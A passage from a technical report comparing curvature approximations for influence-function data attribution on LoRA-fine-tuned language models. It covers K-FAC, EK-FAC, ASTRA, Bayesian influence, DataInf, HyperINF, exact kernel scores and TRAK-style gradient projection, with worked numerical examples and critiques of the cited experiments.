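G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀSᵢJᵢ, Sᵢ = diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ

where Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and pᵢ is the list of predicted probabilities. As in the one-output case, the discarded part R contains the network's own second derivatives, multiplied by the slopes of the loss.

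R is small when the model fits every training example almost perfectly, because the slopes are then close to zero. Language models rarely fit text this well, since many next tokens are hard to predict. A low average gradient is not enough to make R small. In a LoRA layer, R includes an interaction between A and B.

For the usual classification loss, G equals the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of gradients when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher uses the actual labels instead, and the difference can be large. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The curvature of the loss with respect to the model's output is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but the squared gradient for the actual label is 0.1² = 0.01. If the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the curvature is still 0.09, but the squared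 gradient is 0.81. The empirical Fisher underestimates the curvature for examples the model fits well and overestimates it for those it fits badly.

The next approximation keeps only the blocks of G that belong to single layers:

G ≈ diag(G₁, …, G_L)

A block-diagonal approximation allows each layer's block to be inverted separately. It discards the blocks that link two layers, which are large when changes to either layer affect the model's outputs in similar ways. Hong cites a theoretical result that these blocks become relatively small as the number of output classes grows. The approximation would therefore suit language models, which have tens of thousands of possible tokens, but the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation.

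A block for one 4,096 by 4,096 layer still has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks it by using the form of a layer's gradient, which is the product of the layer's input a and the gradient δ at its output. The block is then the average of a Kronecker product, written ⊗, which replaces each entry of one matrix with that entry times the whole of another. K-FAC swaps the average of the product for the product of the averages:

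G_ℓ = E[aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[δδᵀ]

The two factors for the layer above have 33.6 million entries in total, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of their Kronecker product. But K-FAC ignores any link between the size of the input, a, and the size of the gradient, δ, on the same example. Suppose a layer has one weight, and half the examples have a² = 9 and δ² = 1 while the other half have a² = 1 and δ² = 9. The true average of a²δ² is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of a² and δ² and gets 5 × 5 = 25.

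Eigenvalue correction, which turns K-FAC into EK-FAC, repairs this error. The eigenvectors of the two factors combine into a full set of perpendicular directions for the layer. K-FAC gives each direction the product of two eigenvalues as its curvature. EK-FAC keeps the direction vₖ and measures the curvature along it as

sₖ = E[(vₖ·g̃)²]

where g̃ is the layer's gradient for a label drawn from the model's predictions. In the example with one weight, this gives the correct value of 9. To apply the damped inverse, the software rotates the query's gradient into these directions, divides each component by sₖ + λ and rotates back. EK-FAC can't correct the directions themselves. If the true block has eigenvectors that do not come from combining those of two smaller matrices, some of its curvature stays out of reach.

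Fitting EK-FAC takes a fixed amount of work per model, and any number of queries can reuse the result. This made it practical to apply influence functions to language models with about 50 billion parameters, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did. The paper traced outputs to pretraining data and covered only the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. EK-FAC has since become the standard baseline for work on better curvature approximations.

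### Which approximation does the damage

Hong measured how much each of these steps worsens attribution, which required networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. Hong used the Digits dataset of 1,797 handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and trained small networks of varying depth and width on 1,617 of them for 10, 100 or 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). To compute the linear datamodeling score, Hong retrained every configuration on 100 random halves of the data with 50 random seeds each, or 5,000 models per configuration.

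To measure the error of an approximate inverse Hessian, Hong applied it to training gradients, multiplied the results by the true Hessian and calculated their distance from the original gradients. Lower error coincided with a higher LDS in all configurations. The exact Hessian had the highest LDS or roughly matched Gauss-Newton, followed by block-diagonal Gauss-Newton, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table breaks down by step the total error and the total loss of LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

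| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 | Error, 1,000 | LDS loss, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 100 | LDS loss, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 3% | 0% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% | 27% | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 58% | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The two Kronecker steps at the bottom account for 85% to 92% of the error. Hong's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality to a mismatch in K-FAC's eigenvalues, but the results support the claim about quality less well. Together, the two Kronecker steps cause more than half of the LDS loss in only three of the eight configurations. After 10 epochs, the switch to Gauss-Newton adds just 4% of the error but causes 72% of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs, the largest share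 of the LDS loss comes from ignoring the links between layers. An approximation can therefore have a small error by this measure and still lose much of its attribution quality.

These percentages are shares of the LDS loss and do not measure its size. As training continues, every method's score rises and the gaps between methods narrow, so a better approximation improves the score less near convergence. Greater depth lowers every method's LDS and widens the gaps. The most practical result is probably that going from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for 18% to 46% of the LDS loss in every configuration. EK-FAC avoids that loss while using the same factors, so there is little reason to use K-FAC instead.

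It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a fine-tuned language model. Hong's networks have at most about ten thousand parameters, start from random weights and contain no attention layers. Instead of damping, Hong discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in size. A flat direction can therefore have a weight of up to 10,000, so small mistakes about which directions are flat can have large effects. With the heavy damping that Klochkov and Liu used for language models, replacing one curvature matrix with another should change the scores much less. But transformers are deep, and in Hong's experiments both the links between layers and the errors in EK-FAC's directions grew with depth. The experiment is good evidence that better curvature can improve attribution in a network that violates the assumptions of the classical derivation, but its percentages are not a guide to how much a LoRA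 user would gain.

### Combining EK-FAC with an iterative solver

EK-FAC has a fixed error that more computation can't remove. LiSSA has no such error but converges slowly. With the settings above for Llama-1, the error in a direction with no curvature shrinks by 0.25% per step, and 8% of it is left after 1,000 steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two in a method called ASTRA, which multiplies each LiSSA step by the EK-FAC inverse:

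uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G̃ₜ + λI)uₜ₋₁ − q]

Here P is the EK-FAC matrix, G̃ₜ is the Gauss-Newton matrix estimated from a batch, and α is the step size. If u₀ = 0 and α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it.

The multiplication helps because it evens out the curvature. If EK-FAC were right to within a factor of two in every direction, the rescaled curvatures would all lie between 0.5 and 2. Without batch noise, a step size of 0.5 would then cut the error by at least a quarter per step, leaving less than 6% after ten steps. Real batches are noisy, so the steps need to be smaller, but ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. In a comparison on four tasks, the best step size for ASTRA was always 0.01, while the best for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1.

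ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all of the seven settings tested, which included small regression and image tasks and one language model. Its scores reached around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several models trained with different random seeds. The most striking gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, where the averaged scores rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6. But EK-FAC makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers, so there is less to gain from correcting it on a transformer. The language model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 text sequences, with 1,000 retrained models as ground truth. This setting is much closer to the subject of this report than handwritten digits are, although the fine-tuning updated the full weights rather than LoRA adapters.

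A further experiment split the solution for two image tasks by curvature and computed the LDS from the steeper directions alone. Leaving out the flat directions lowered the LDS considerably, and the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in them, even after the steep ones had converged. Stopping LiSSA early weakens these flat directions, because stopping after J steps with step size α acts like extra damping of roughly 1/(αJ). On the MNIST digits, the experiment set the damping λ to 0.0001 and α to 0.1, so stopping after 1,000 steps would add damping of about 0.01, a hundred times the intended value, and would test a different score from the one specified.

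### When the Hessian has no inverse

The inverse that these methods approximate may not, strictly speaking, exist. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that a network's flat directions leave the classical influence function undefined.

The usual solution is to use the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which always has an inverse, but the score then depends on the damping strength λ, which the user has to pick. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* instead derives λ from the training run. It divides training into segments, sets the damping for each segment to one over the product of its learning rate and its number of steps, and then averages over segments. This gives 0.0052 for MNIST. The damping then at least reflects how far training could have moved the parameters.

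Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse altogether. They replace the single set of trained parameters θ̂ with a probability distribution around it:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ βᵢℓ(zᵢ; θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²)

Parameters with a low training loss are more probable, and γ keeps the distribution close to the trained model. Each weight βᵢ starts at 1. The derivative of the average query loss under this distribution with respect to βᵢ is −Cov(ℓ(zᵢ; θ), ℓ(z′; θ)). With the sign convention used here, the Bayesian influence function is therefore the covariance of the two losses. If the losses tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, training on the example lowers the query loss.

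When the training loss is quadratic, the distribution is normal with covariance (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the summed loss. If the two individual losses are roughly linear over the spread of this distribution, their covariance is q·(H + γI)⁻¹g, the damped influence function. The two approaches differ when the loss is not quadratic. For example, if a model has a single parameter with total training loss θ⁴, and γ is zero, the Hessian at the minimum is zero, so computing the classical score would require dividing by zero. But the distribution proportional to exp(−θ⁴) has a variance of about 0.34, which gives a finite score of about 0.34·q·g for losses with slopes q and g.

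To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. For each sample, they record the loss on every training example and query. The method needs no per-example gradients and works for any layer type, whereas EK-FAC is limited to linear and convolutional layers. That limit doesn't matter for LoRA, since its adapters are linear.

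On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC's LDS to within the margin of error on larger datasets and slightly exceeded it on smaller ones. Both beat gradient similarity. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small model. On the largest Pythia language model timed, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster, but with only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, too few to amortize the time spent fitting EK-FAC. With 5,900 fine-tuning examples and the same 2,000 draws, the Bayesian method would need 11.8 million forward passes. Once fitted, EK-FAC needs 5,900 training gradients, which LoRA makes small enough to store and reuse.

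The method did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned Pythia with 14 million parameters, the test nearest to fine-tuning a large language model. Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling from language models, which better samplers might reduce. They also have no rigorous way to choose γ, which plays the same role as λ in a damped influence function, so a user who replaces the inverse with a covariance must still decide how far the parameters may move.

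## The case for cheap second-order scores on low-rank adapters

EK-FAC, ASTRA and the Bayesian scores all work around a curvature matrix that is too large to write out. LoRA makes that matrix much smaller, and some researchers argue that a far simpler approximation is then good enough.

The sizes in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) are typical. It fine-tunes the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 with rank-8 adapters and computes influence only on the adapter weights, about 1.2 million parameters. Their Hessian has about 1.4 trillion entries, against roughly 10¹⁸ for the whole model. This matrix is still too large to invert directly, so the method solves (H + λI)u = q as an optimisation problem, but each step takes much less compute than it would for the whole model. Handling each adapter matrix separately shrinks the problem further. At width 4,096 and rank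 8, one adapter matrix has 32,768 parameters, and its block of the Hessian would take about 4 gigabytes.

Kwon and colleagues go further. Their method, DataInf, replaces the inverse with a formula that needs no solver at all.

### What an adapter's gradient contains

Let D be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the full weight matrix W. Since W = W0 + s·BA, the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂A = s·BᵀD and ∂ℓ/∂B = s·DAᵀ

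Write D_q for the query's full-weight gradient, D_g for the training example's, and ⟨X, Y⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries. The dot product of the two adapter gradients is then

s²⟨D_q, BBᵀD_g⟩ + s²⟨D_q, D_gAᵀA⟩

With full fine-tuning, the dot product would be ⟨D_q, D_g⟩. LoRA instead passes the training example's gradient through two filters. BBᵀ keeps only the r output directions that B can write to, and AᵀA keeps only the r input directions that A responds to. Each filter also weights the directions it keeps by the squared size of B or A along them. Any part of the gradient that both filters remove contributes nothing, which is appropriate because small changes to A and B cannot move W in that direction.

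At the beginning of fine-tuning, B is zero and A is random, so the gradient for A is zero and the whole score comes from the gradient for B. Averaged over many random draws, AᵀA is proportional to the identity matrix, so the score is a noisy version of the full-weight dot product, with each layer input reduced to r random combinations. To avoid such gradients, Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2024), in *HyperINF*, trained the adapters for one epoch before using the scores to select data. Even after a short fine-tuning run, B is probably still small, in which case the gradient for A contributes little to the score.

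The same formulas show that LoRA gradients have the form EK-FAC needs, a sum of products of a layer's inputs and output gradients. If D = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ, then the gradient for A is s·Σₜ (Bᵀδₜ)aₜᵀ and the gradient for B is s·Σₜ δₜ(Aaₜ)ᵀ. Kwon and colleagues doubted that LoRA gradients have this form, and both they and Zhou and colleagues left EK-FAC, arguably the strongest competitor, out of their LoRA comparisons.

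### The same model with different scores

Multiplying A by a number c and dividing B by c leaves BA unchanged, and so the model gives exactly the same outputs. The gradient for A becomes c times smaller, however, and the gradient for B becomes c times larger. If the two matrices contributed P_A and P_B to a dot product, the new score is

P_A/c² + c²P_B

Suppose one training example has P_A = 4 and P_B = 1, and another has P_A = 1 and P_B = 3. Their scores are 5 and 4, so the first example ranks higher. With c = 2, the scores become 5 and 12.25, so the second example ranks higher. Grad-Cos has the same problem, since scaling the combined gradient to length one does not restore the balance between A and B.

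A training run ends with one particular A and B, so the score is well defined. But the balance between the two matrices depends partly on choices unrelated to the training data, such as the initial scale of A.

Undamped curvature removes the problem. When the gradients for A shrink by a factor of c, the curvature along each direction of A shrinks by c², and so does the product of the two gradients. The ratio stays the same. Damping brings the dependence back, because λ does not shrink along with the curvature. If the curvature matrix has separate blocks for A and B, rescaling changes the influence score to

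Σₖ qₖgₖ/(hₖ + c²λ) for A, and Σₖ qₖgₖ/(hₖ + λ/c²) for B

where qₖ, gₖ and hₖ are the values before rescaling. Setting c = 2 therefore has the same effect as damping A four times as strongly and B four times as weakly. When λ is small compared with the curvature, this hardly matters. When λ is large, the influence score inherits the dot product's problem.

One fix is to set λ separately for each matrix, in proportion to the average squared gradient. Kwon and colleagues use a rule like this, setting λ to a tenth of the mean squared gradient entry in each layer. If the software treats A and B as separate layers, c cancels out. However, the rule does not correct for every change that leaves BA unchanged. Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A can stretch one of the r components while shrinking another, and a single λ per matrix cannot compensate for that.

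### The DataInf formula

DataInf works one layer at a time and starts from the damped empirical Fisher, (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI, where gᵢ is the layer's gradient for training example i. It therefore inherits the empirical Fisher's reliance on the actual labels. It then swaps the inverse and the average:

[(1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)]⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The two sides are not equal in general. For the numbers 1 and 9, the reciprocal of the average is 0.2, while the average of the reciprocals is about 0.56. The advantage of the right-hand side is that every matrix in it is a single outer product plus a multiple of the identity, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of such a matrix directly:

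(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)·(I − gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²))

Averaging these and multiplying by the two gradients gives the score for one layer,

(1/λ)·[q·g − (1/n) Σᵢ (q·gᵢ)(gᵢ·g)/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

and the full score is the sum over layers. The formula contains nothing but dot products between gradients.

For a layer with p parameters and n training examples, the number of operations DataInf needs is proportional to np. Building the Fisher matrix and inverting it directly takes on the order of np² + p³. With 5,900 examples and 32,768 parameters, that is about 2 × 10⁸ operations for DataInf and 4 × 10¹³ for direct inversion, ignoring constant factors. LiSSA can also take on the order of np operations per step, but DataInf needs no repeated steps and has no step size to tune.

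Kwon and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the swap. They expand each inverse around the inverse of the average. The first-order errors cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves squared deviations divided by λ³. If the gradient entries are bounded, the squared deviations grow at most in proportion to p². They conclude that DataInf suits LoRA because p is small, but add that the bound may be pessimistic.

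The bound is too loose to support that conclusion. Both sides of the swap have eigenvalues between 0 and 1/λ, so they cannot differ by more than 1/λ, whatever p is. The bound in the proof always exceeds this. For the same reason, the bound's quadratic growth is not evidence that DataInf fails on large layers, although Zhou and colleagues cite it to suggest this. Only experiments can show whether the swap is accurate.

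### How DataInf performs in tests

Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with the exact score, which uses the same damped Fisher without the swap. They flipped 20% of the labels in four two-class text datasets and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on them with LoRA. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, the correlation with the exact score at rank 1 was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf had the highest correlation on every dataset at every rank tested, but its correlation generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 2 to 4.

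A correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation in the exact scores unexplained. It was also measured at rank 1, the lowest possible, while LoRA users often choose ranks from 8 to 64. The LiSSA result is also doubtful, because Kwon and colleagues ran it for ten steps with an update rule equivalent to a step size of 1, whereas Klochkov and Liu's settings for language models call for hundreds of much smaller steps.

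DataInf then beat both alternatives at finding the flipped labels on all four datasets, and did about as well as the exact score, sometimes better. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the exact score is not designed for this task, since a correctly labelled but ambiguous example can also have a large influence. But if an approximation can beat the exact score at finding flipped labels, that task is a poor measure of the approximation's accuracy. On a dataset of question pairs, scoring 4,500 examples took DataInf 13 seconds, LiSSA 70 seconds and the exact method 11,279 seconds.

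The most impressive results come from Llama-2-13B-chat, fine-tuned at rank 8. Kwon and colleagues built three small datasets, each with ten classes of 90 training and 10 test examples. In two datasets, the classes were types of arithmetic word problem. They counted a method as successful if it gave higher scores to training examples from the query's class than to other training examples. AUC is the chance that a same-class example outranks one from another class, and recall is the share of the 90 top-ranked examples that belong to the query's class.

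| Dataset | Dot product AUC | DataInf AUC | Dot product recall | DataInf recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Maths problems, answer only | 0.770 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| Maths problems, with reasoning | 0.772 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.996 |

The gap on the maths problems is very large, but it measures whether a method recognises the type of problem, not whether the examples affected the answer. Each type follows a fixed template with different numbers, so simple text matching would probably also do well. The fine-tuned model got only 20% of the answer-only problems right, so examples of the same type may not have taught it much. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on proxies of this kind. DataInf's lead in AUC was smaller in two further tests on an image generator, at 0.820 to 0.692 for matching styles and 0.865 to 0.820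 for matching subjects.

*In2Core* (2024) used DataInf to choose half of 50,000 training conversations for fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The selected half gave lower perplexity than a random half. According to the text, it also beat the full dataset, but a figure caption makes an exception for the full dataset. Gemma-2B scored 0.30 on the knowledge test MMLU after training on the selected half and 0.32 after training on everything. The 250 conversations used to measure perplexity were also the queries used to select the data, which favours the method. The experiment also did not compare DataInf with dot products, so it cannot show that the second-order part of DataInf contributed anything.

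DataInf also needs more storage or computation than its formula suggests, because it goes through the training gradients twice and the software must either store them all or recompute them. With 50,000 examples, storage became the bottleneck for *In2Core*, so it computed the scores from a subset of the layers.

### Why DataInf often agrees with the dot product

Wei and colleagues compared both DataInf and plain gradient dot products with further training. The two methods' scores were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.95. DataInf matched further training slightly better, but its accuracy decayed as training went on, like that of a first-order method. Wei and colleagues infer that the sum subtracted from q·g in the DataInf formula is usually small.

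This seems to contradict the Llama results. The models were different: Wei and colleagues used small networks for tabular data, an image classifier and a BERT model with all its weights fine-tuned, and none of them used LoRA. But the formula itself explains how both results can be right. For one layer, the DataInf score is

(1/λ)·q·(I − C)g, with C = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)

The eigenvalues of each term in C sum to ‖gᵢ‖²/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²), which is always less than 1, so the eigenvalues of C are non-negative and also sum to less than 1. DataInf multiplies the dot product's weight along each eigenvector of C by one minus the eigenvalue. It can therefore cut the weight by half or more in at most one direction, and by a tenth or more in at most nine. The exact inverse has no such limit and can cut the weight substantially in thousands of directions.

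If the training gradients point in many different directions, C is spread thinly across them and the DataInf score is almost a dot product. With 5,900 perpendicular gradients, each DataInf score is less than 0.02% below the dot product. If the gradients share one strong direction, C concentrates there and DataInf removes most of that direction's contribution to the score.

Two datasets made up for this report show the difference. Each has two training examples. In both cases, the model has one layer with two parameters, and λ is 0.5.

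| Training gradients | Query gradient | Dot products | DataInf scores | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2.22 and 1.33 | 0.80 and 1.00 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 1) | 10 and 8 | 4.38 and 0.76 | 1.61 and 0.28 |

For the gradient (2, 0), DataInf gives (1/0.5)·[2 − ½·(2·4)/(0.5 + 4)] = 2.22. The two gradients in the top row are perpendicular, so DataInf changes little and keeps the dot-product order. The exact score reverses that order because the longer gradient lies in a direction of higher curvature.

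In the bottom row, both training gradients point mostly along the first parameter, and this shared direction makes their dot products almost equal. DataInf removes most of the shared direction, leaving mainly the second parameter, where the gradients differ. The DataInf scores have a ratio of 5.75, the same as the exact scores. They match perfectly only because the example has two parameters and two gradients of equal length, but it still shows DataInf reducing the influence of a shared direction, as a second-order score should.

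The maths problems may resemble the bottom row. All 900 training examples are questions in the same style with numerical answers, so their gradients could easily share a large component unrelated to the type of problem. Another possible explanation, based on Wei and colleagues' reading of the formula, is that DataInf divides each layer's dot product by that layer's own λ. A layer with large gradients has a large λ, so this division stops it from dominating the total even when C is negligible. The division uses no curvature in the usual sense. A dot product with the same layer weights would distinguish between the two explanations, but Kwon and colleagues did not include one.

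### HyperINF

HyperINF avoids the swap by making the matrix small enough to invert. The gradient of an adapter matrix B has d rows and r columns. Flattening it into a vector of dr numbers, as the standard influence function does, leads to a Fisher matrix with (dr)² entries. Zhou and colleagues keep the gradient as a matrix Γ and assume that its r columns are independent, follow the same distribution and have mean zero. The Fisher then consists of r identical blocks, so one d × d block is enough. Dropping a constant factor, the score is

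⟨Γ_q, (V + λI)⁻¹Γ_g⟩, with V = (1/n) Σᵢ ΓᵢΓᵢᵀ

At width 4,096 and rank 8, V has 16.8 million entries, compared with 1.07 billion for the full block. The size of V does not grow with the rank.

The assumption that the columns of Γ all have the same distribution is strong, because rescaling an adapter can break it. Multiplying one row of A by 10 and dividing the matching column of B by 10 does not change the model, but it makes one column of Γ ten times larger. The assumption can therefore hold for one version of an adapter and fail for another that behaves identically. In a test at rank 8, however, V worked about as well as the full Fisher for finding mislabelled examples, and slightly better on two datasets.

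Zhou and colleagues invert the matrix V + λI with Schulz's method, which starts from a rough guess X and repeatedly replaces it with X(2I − (V + λI)X). Each step squares the error I − (V + λI)X. For example, if the method is used to invert the number 4 from a starting guess of 0.1, it gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. LiSSA's error shrinks only by a constant factor per step, so Schulz's method needs far fewer steps. Each step of Schulz's method multiplies whole matrices, which GPUs do well. On an A100, HyperINF was the fastest of the three curvature methods timed, with DataInf next and LiSSA about four times slower. On a CPU, HyperINF was the slowest.

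Zhou and colleagues first tested the inversion on artificial matrices built from random vectors. HyperINF reached a low error at every size, while the errors of DataInf and LiSSA grew with the number of dimensions. This setup puts both of those methods at a disadvantage. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and DataInf then barely differs from a dot product. LiSSA again ran with a step size of 1, which converges only if every eigenvalue is below 2. With 200 random vectors in 512 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is close to 7, so LiSSA was bound to diverge.

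The comparison on real data is more informative. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at rank 16 on six text datasets with 20% of the labels flipped, and counted how many of the flipped examples each method ranked in its top 20% or 40%.

| Method | Found in top 20% | Found in top 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20% | 40% |
| LiSSA | 36% | 46% |
| Dot product | 50% | 58% |
| DataInf | 52% | 61% |
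| HyperINF | 58% | 72% |

DataInf's lead over the dot product nearly disappears at rank 16. In the top 20%, the dot product was slightly ahead on two of the six datasets, and most of DataInf's average lead came from one dataset with large variation between runs. This fits what Wei and colleagues found, and suggests that the clear advantage Kwon and colleagues measured at low ranks does not carry over to the ranks people commonly use. HyperINF has a larger lead over the dot product, although DataInf beat it on one dataset. Since HyperINF and DataInf both start from the empirical Fisher, this is some evidence that inverting the average properly matters, even with a cruder matrix.

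DataInf's advantage in selecting training data is harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues scored the training examples for four multiple-choice reasoning tasks and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the best 20%. Average accuracy was 48.1% with HyperINF, 47.1% with DataInf, 46.9% with dot products and 46.1% with random selection. On three of the tasks, the models did little better than guessing. For example, the best method reached 19.7% on a task with eight options, where chance is 12.5%. When the same team fine-tuned all the weights on a selected 40% of the data, accuracy was 60.3% with HyperINF, 54.8% with dot products, 53.1% with DataInf and 49.1% with EK-FAC. In a test on a model that takes images and text, DataInf did slightly better than the dot product when selecting 5% of the data and slightly worse when selecting 20%.

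Only one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments compares the scores with the effect of removing data. For each method, they sorted the training set by score, split it into five groups and retrained without each group in turn. They computed the rank correlation between the groups' average scores and the changes in validation loss. HyperINF's correlation was at least 0.7 on four of the six datasets. The average over all six was 0.57 for HyperINF, 0.16 for LiSSA, 0.02 for DataInf and −0.27 for the dot product. With five groups, a random order reaches 0.7 about one time in nine, so one such result is weak evidence, but four out of six would be unlikely by chance. Each method's scores defined its own groups, so the methods were tested on different removals. The experiment is still the best evidence here that a second-order score that takes little compute can do better than a dot product on LoRA models.

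### Exact scores for small datasets

Many fine-tuning datasets are small enough that neither approximation is needed. Take one layer, let t be the list of the query's dot products with the n training gradients, and let K be the n × n matrix of dot products between the training gradients themselves. A standard matrix identity then gives the exact scores of all the training examples at once:

scores = n·(K + nλI)⁻¹t

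For the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), K has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and nλ is 1, so the formula gives 2·2/5 = 0.8 and 2·1/2 = 1.0, which match the exact scores in the table. Unlike a plain dot product, the empirical Fisher corrects each training example's similarity to the query for the length of that example's gradient and for its overlap with the other training gradients.

The size of K depends on the number of examples, not the number of parameters. With 5,900 examples, K has 35 million entries and takes up 139 megabytes. Computing it for a matrix of 32,768 parameters takes about a trillion multiplications, or about a second on a data-centre graphics processor. Kwon and colleagues judged that exact scores would take too much computation for Llama-2-13B-chat, but with 900 training examples each inversion would have involved only a 900 × 900 matrix. For a dataset of that size, the swap in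 DataInf saves little and reduces accuracy. With the 50,000 conversations in *In2Core*, K would take up 10 gigabytes for every adapter matrix, so a less demanding approximation makes more sense.

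## The case for compressing gradients before applying curvature

For a few thousand fine-tuning examples, the matrix K of dot products between training gradients gives exact scores with little computation. With 100,000 examples, K takes up 40 gigabytes for every adapter matrix, and the gradients used to compute it need far more space. A developer with a single query can compute each training gradient, use it and discard it. But most investigations involve many queries, and each new batch needs the same training gradients again.

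Some researchers therefore treat storage as the main limit on attribution. They compress each training gradient to a short vector, store the vectors on disk and estimate the curvature from them. The curvature matrix is then small enough to invert exactly, without an iterative solver or DataInf's approximation. Shorter vectors are also faster to load from disk. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed an existing compression method on 1,000 queries and found that loading gradients from disk took 96% of its 211 seconds.

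### How much space 100,000 gradients take up

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has 32 blocks of width 4,096, with rank-8 adapters on four attention matrices in each block. It then has 128 adapted layers with 65,536 trained parameters each, or 8.4 million in total. The storage figures below assume two bytes per number.

| Stored for each example | Size per example | Size for 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
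| Full adapter gradient | 16.8 MB | 1,678 GB |
| Vector a sixteenth as long | 1.05 MB | 105 GB |
| Vector of 4,096 numbers | 8.2 KB | 0.82 GB |

The curvature matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers takes up only 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry. With 5,900 examples instead of 100,000, the full adapter gradients would take up 99 gigabytes, so compression matters much less for a small dataset.

### Why random projection roughly preserves dot products

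Random projection multiplies a gradient of length p by a k × p matrix P of random numbers, where k is much smaller than p. If the entries of P are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/k, then the average of (Pq)·(Pg) over many draws of P is exactly q·g. Any single draw gives a noisy estimate. For normally distributed entries, its standard deviation is

√((‖q‖²‖g‖² + (q·g)²)/k)

The original length p does not appear in this formula, so projecting 7 billion numbers adds no more noise than projecting 8 million. For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length one, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1/√k, which is 0.016 when k is 4,096. A cosine of 0.3 is easy to distinguish from zero at this noise level, but 0.005 is too small. Yao and colleagues found that training gradients can be this close to perpendicular. Halving the noise requires quadrupling k.

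Projection can change influence scores even when it nearly preserves every dot product. For example, if 100,000 training gradients are perpendicular and have length one, K is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1. After projection to 4,096 dimensions, the lengths are still close to 1 and the cosines close to 0. But the projected gradients span at most 4,096 dimensions, so the new K has 4,096 eigenvalues that average about 24, and the other 95,904 are zero. With little damping, the inverses of these two matrices would be very different. Projection is safer when most of the gradients' length lies in far fewer than k directions, or when the damping is strong enough to hide the difference.

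### Treating a network as a logistic regression

Park and colleagues combined random projection with curvature in TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. They started from logistic regression, for which a standard formula predicts the effect of removing an example very well. TRAK approximates a network as a logistic regression and applies a simplified form of that formula:

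1. Measure the model's output as the log-odds of the correct answer, f = log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the answer's probability. The loss −log π then equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the loss of a logistic regression.
2. Treat f as linear in the parameters near their trained values. The gradient ∇f of each example now plays the role of its input features.
3. Project every ∇f with the same random matrix to a vector φ of k numbers.
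4. Add up the outer products φφᵀ over the training set to get a k × k matrix M, and give example i the score (1 − πᵢ)·φ_query·M⁻¹φᵢ, where 1 − πᵢ reflects how badly the model fits the example.
5. Repeat this for several separately trained models, average the scores and shrink the smallest ones to zero.

The full formula for logistic regression weights each outer product by πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), which would make M the Gauss-Newton matrix of the projected model. It also has a denominator that accounts for removing a whole example rather than slightly reducing its weight. In the earlier example with five data points, this denominator would supply the missing factor of n/(n − 1). Park and colleagues drop both the weights and the denominator because they made little difference in practice.

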